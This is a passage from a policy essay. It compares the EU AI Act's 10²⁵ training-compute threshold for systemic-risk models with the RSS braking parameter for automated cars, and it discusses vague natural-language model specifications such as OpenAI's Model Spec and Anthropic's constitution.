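In RSS, a_max,brake is a limit on the quantity that matters, the front car's braking, and physics gives its exact effect on the safe distance. The computing threshold measures risk less directly. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, which matter because of the risks they create. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, notes that the link between capabilities and systemic risk is still poorly understood.

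They still consider computation the best measure available before a model's release. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing company secrets, and it roughly tracks cost, so the rule applies mainly to the companies with the most money.

The threshold also creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk after considering factors such as how many people use the model and how independently it can act. The threshold is therefore like an RSS distance that a court treats as evidence but not proof.

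The threshold determines which providers have extra duties but doesn't make those duties precise. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation and "loss of human control", and both terms remain vague. Even so, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

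No one has clear authority over a_max,brake, and in practice companies mostly choose its value. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, without a new law, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology.

The threshold hasn't been easy to change, even though one body is responsible for it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the Commission still hadn't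 committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July, a few days before enforcement began.

Better brakes and tyres would slowly make any fixed value of a_max,brake too low, but there would be plenty of time to raise it.

The computing threshold becomes outdated much faster, and it isn't clear which way to move it. Erben and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the present one covers too many older models that probably don't pose a systemic risk. At that rate, the largest training runs would outgrow this tenfold increase in about a year and a half.

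More efficient training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation. But society may adapt to a given level of capability, and regulators can evaluate only so many models, which are reasons to raise it. The choice depends on whether the rule is meant to cover the most advanced current models or every model above a fixed level of capability, which Erben and colleagues treat as an open policy question. Recital 111 is closer to the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

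One proposal is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then update automatically, but a model that was no less capable than before could stop being covered just because someone had trained a bigger one. Recalibrating RSS every year to the gaps drivers actually leave would have a similar flaw.

The measure can also become a less reliable guide to capabilities, because developers now improve models after the main training run and can let a finished model use more computation on each answer. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of what counts towards the total gives developers a reason to design around it. An AI company can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵, whereas a carmaker has no influence over how hard the car in front brakes.

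### Leaving the words vague

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe in ordinary English how each company wants its models to behave. The companies set no numerical threshold for words such as "harm" and expect the model to weigh the circumstances. Both documents also include a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

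This resembles level 2 on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues, which ranks specifications by how much safety they could guarantee. At level 2, an opaque AI system interprets a specification written in natural language. This is one step above asking people to judge a system by intuition, and below the level that RSS reaches. That ranking seems right, since nobody can prove how a model will read a paragraph about harm.

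The scale doesn't show how well a specification works in cases nobody foresaw. Waldron's argument that vague rules make people think about their situation applies better to a language model than to a self-driving car. If someone asking about locks has just mentioned being locked out of her own house, the model can take that into account even if nobody wrote a rule for it.

The model still has to answer or refuse, so it has a threshold, as a self-driving car's braking program does. No engineer chose that threshold, and it may change when the company trains the next version, even if the document stays the same.
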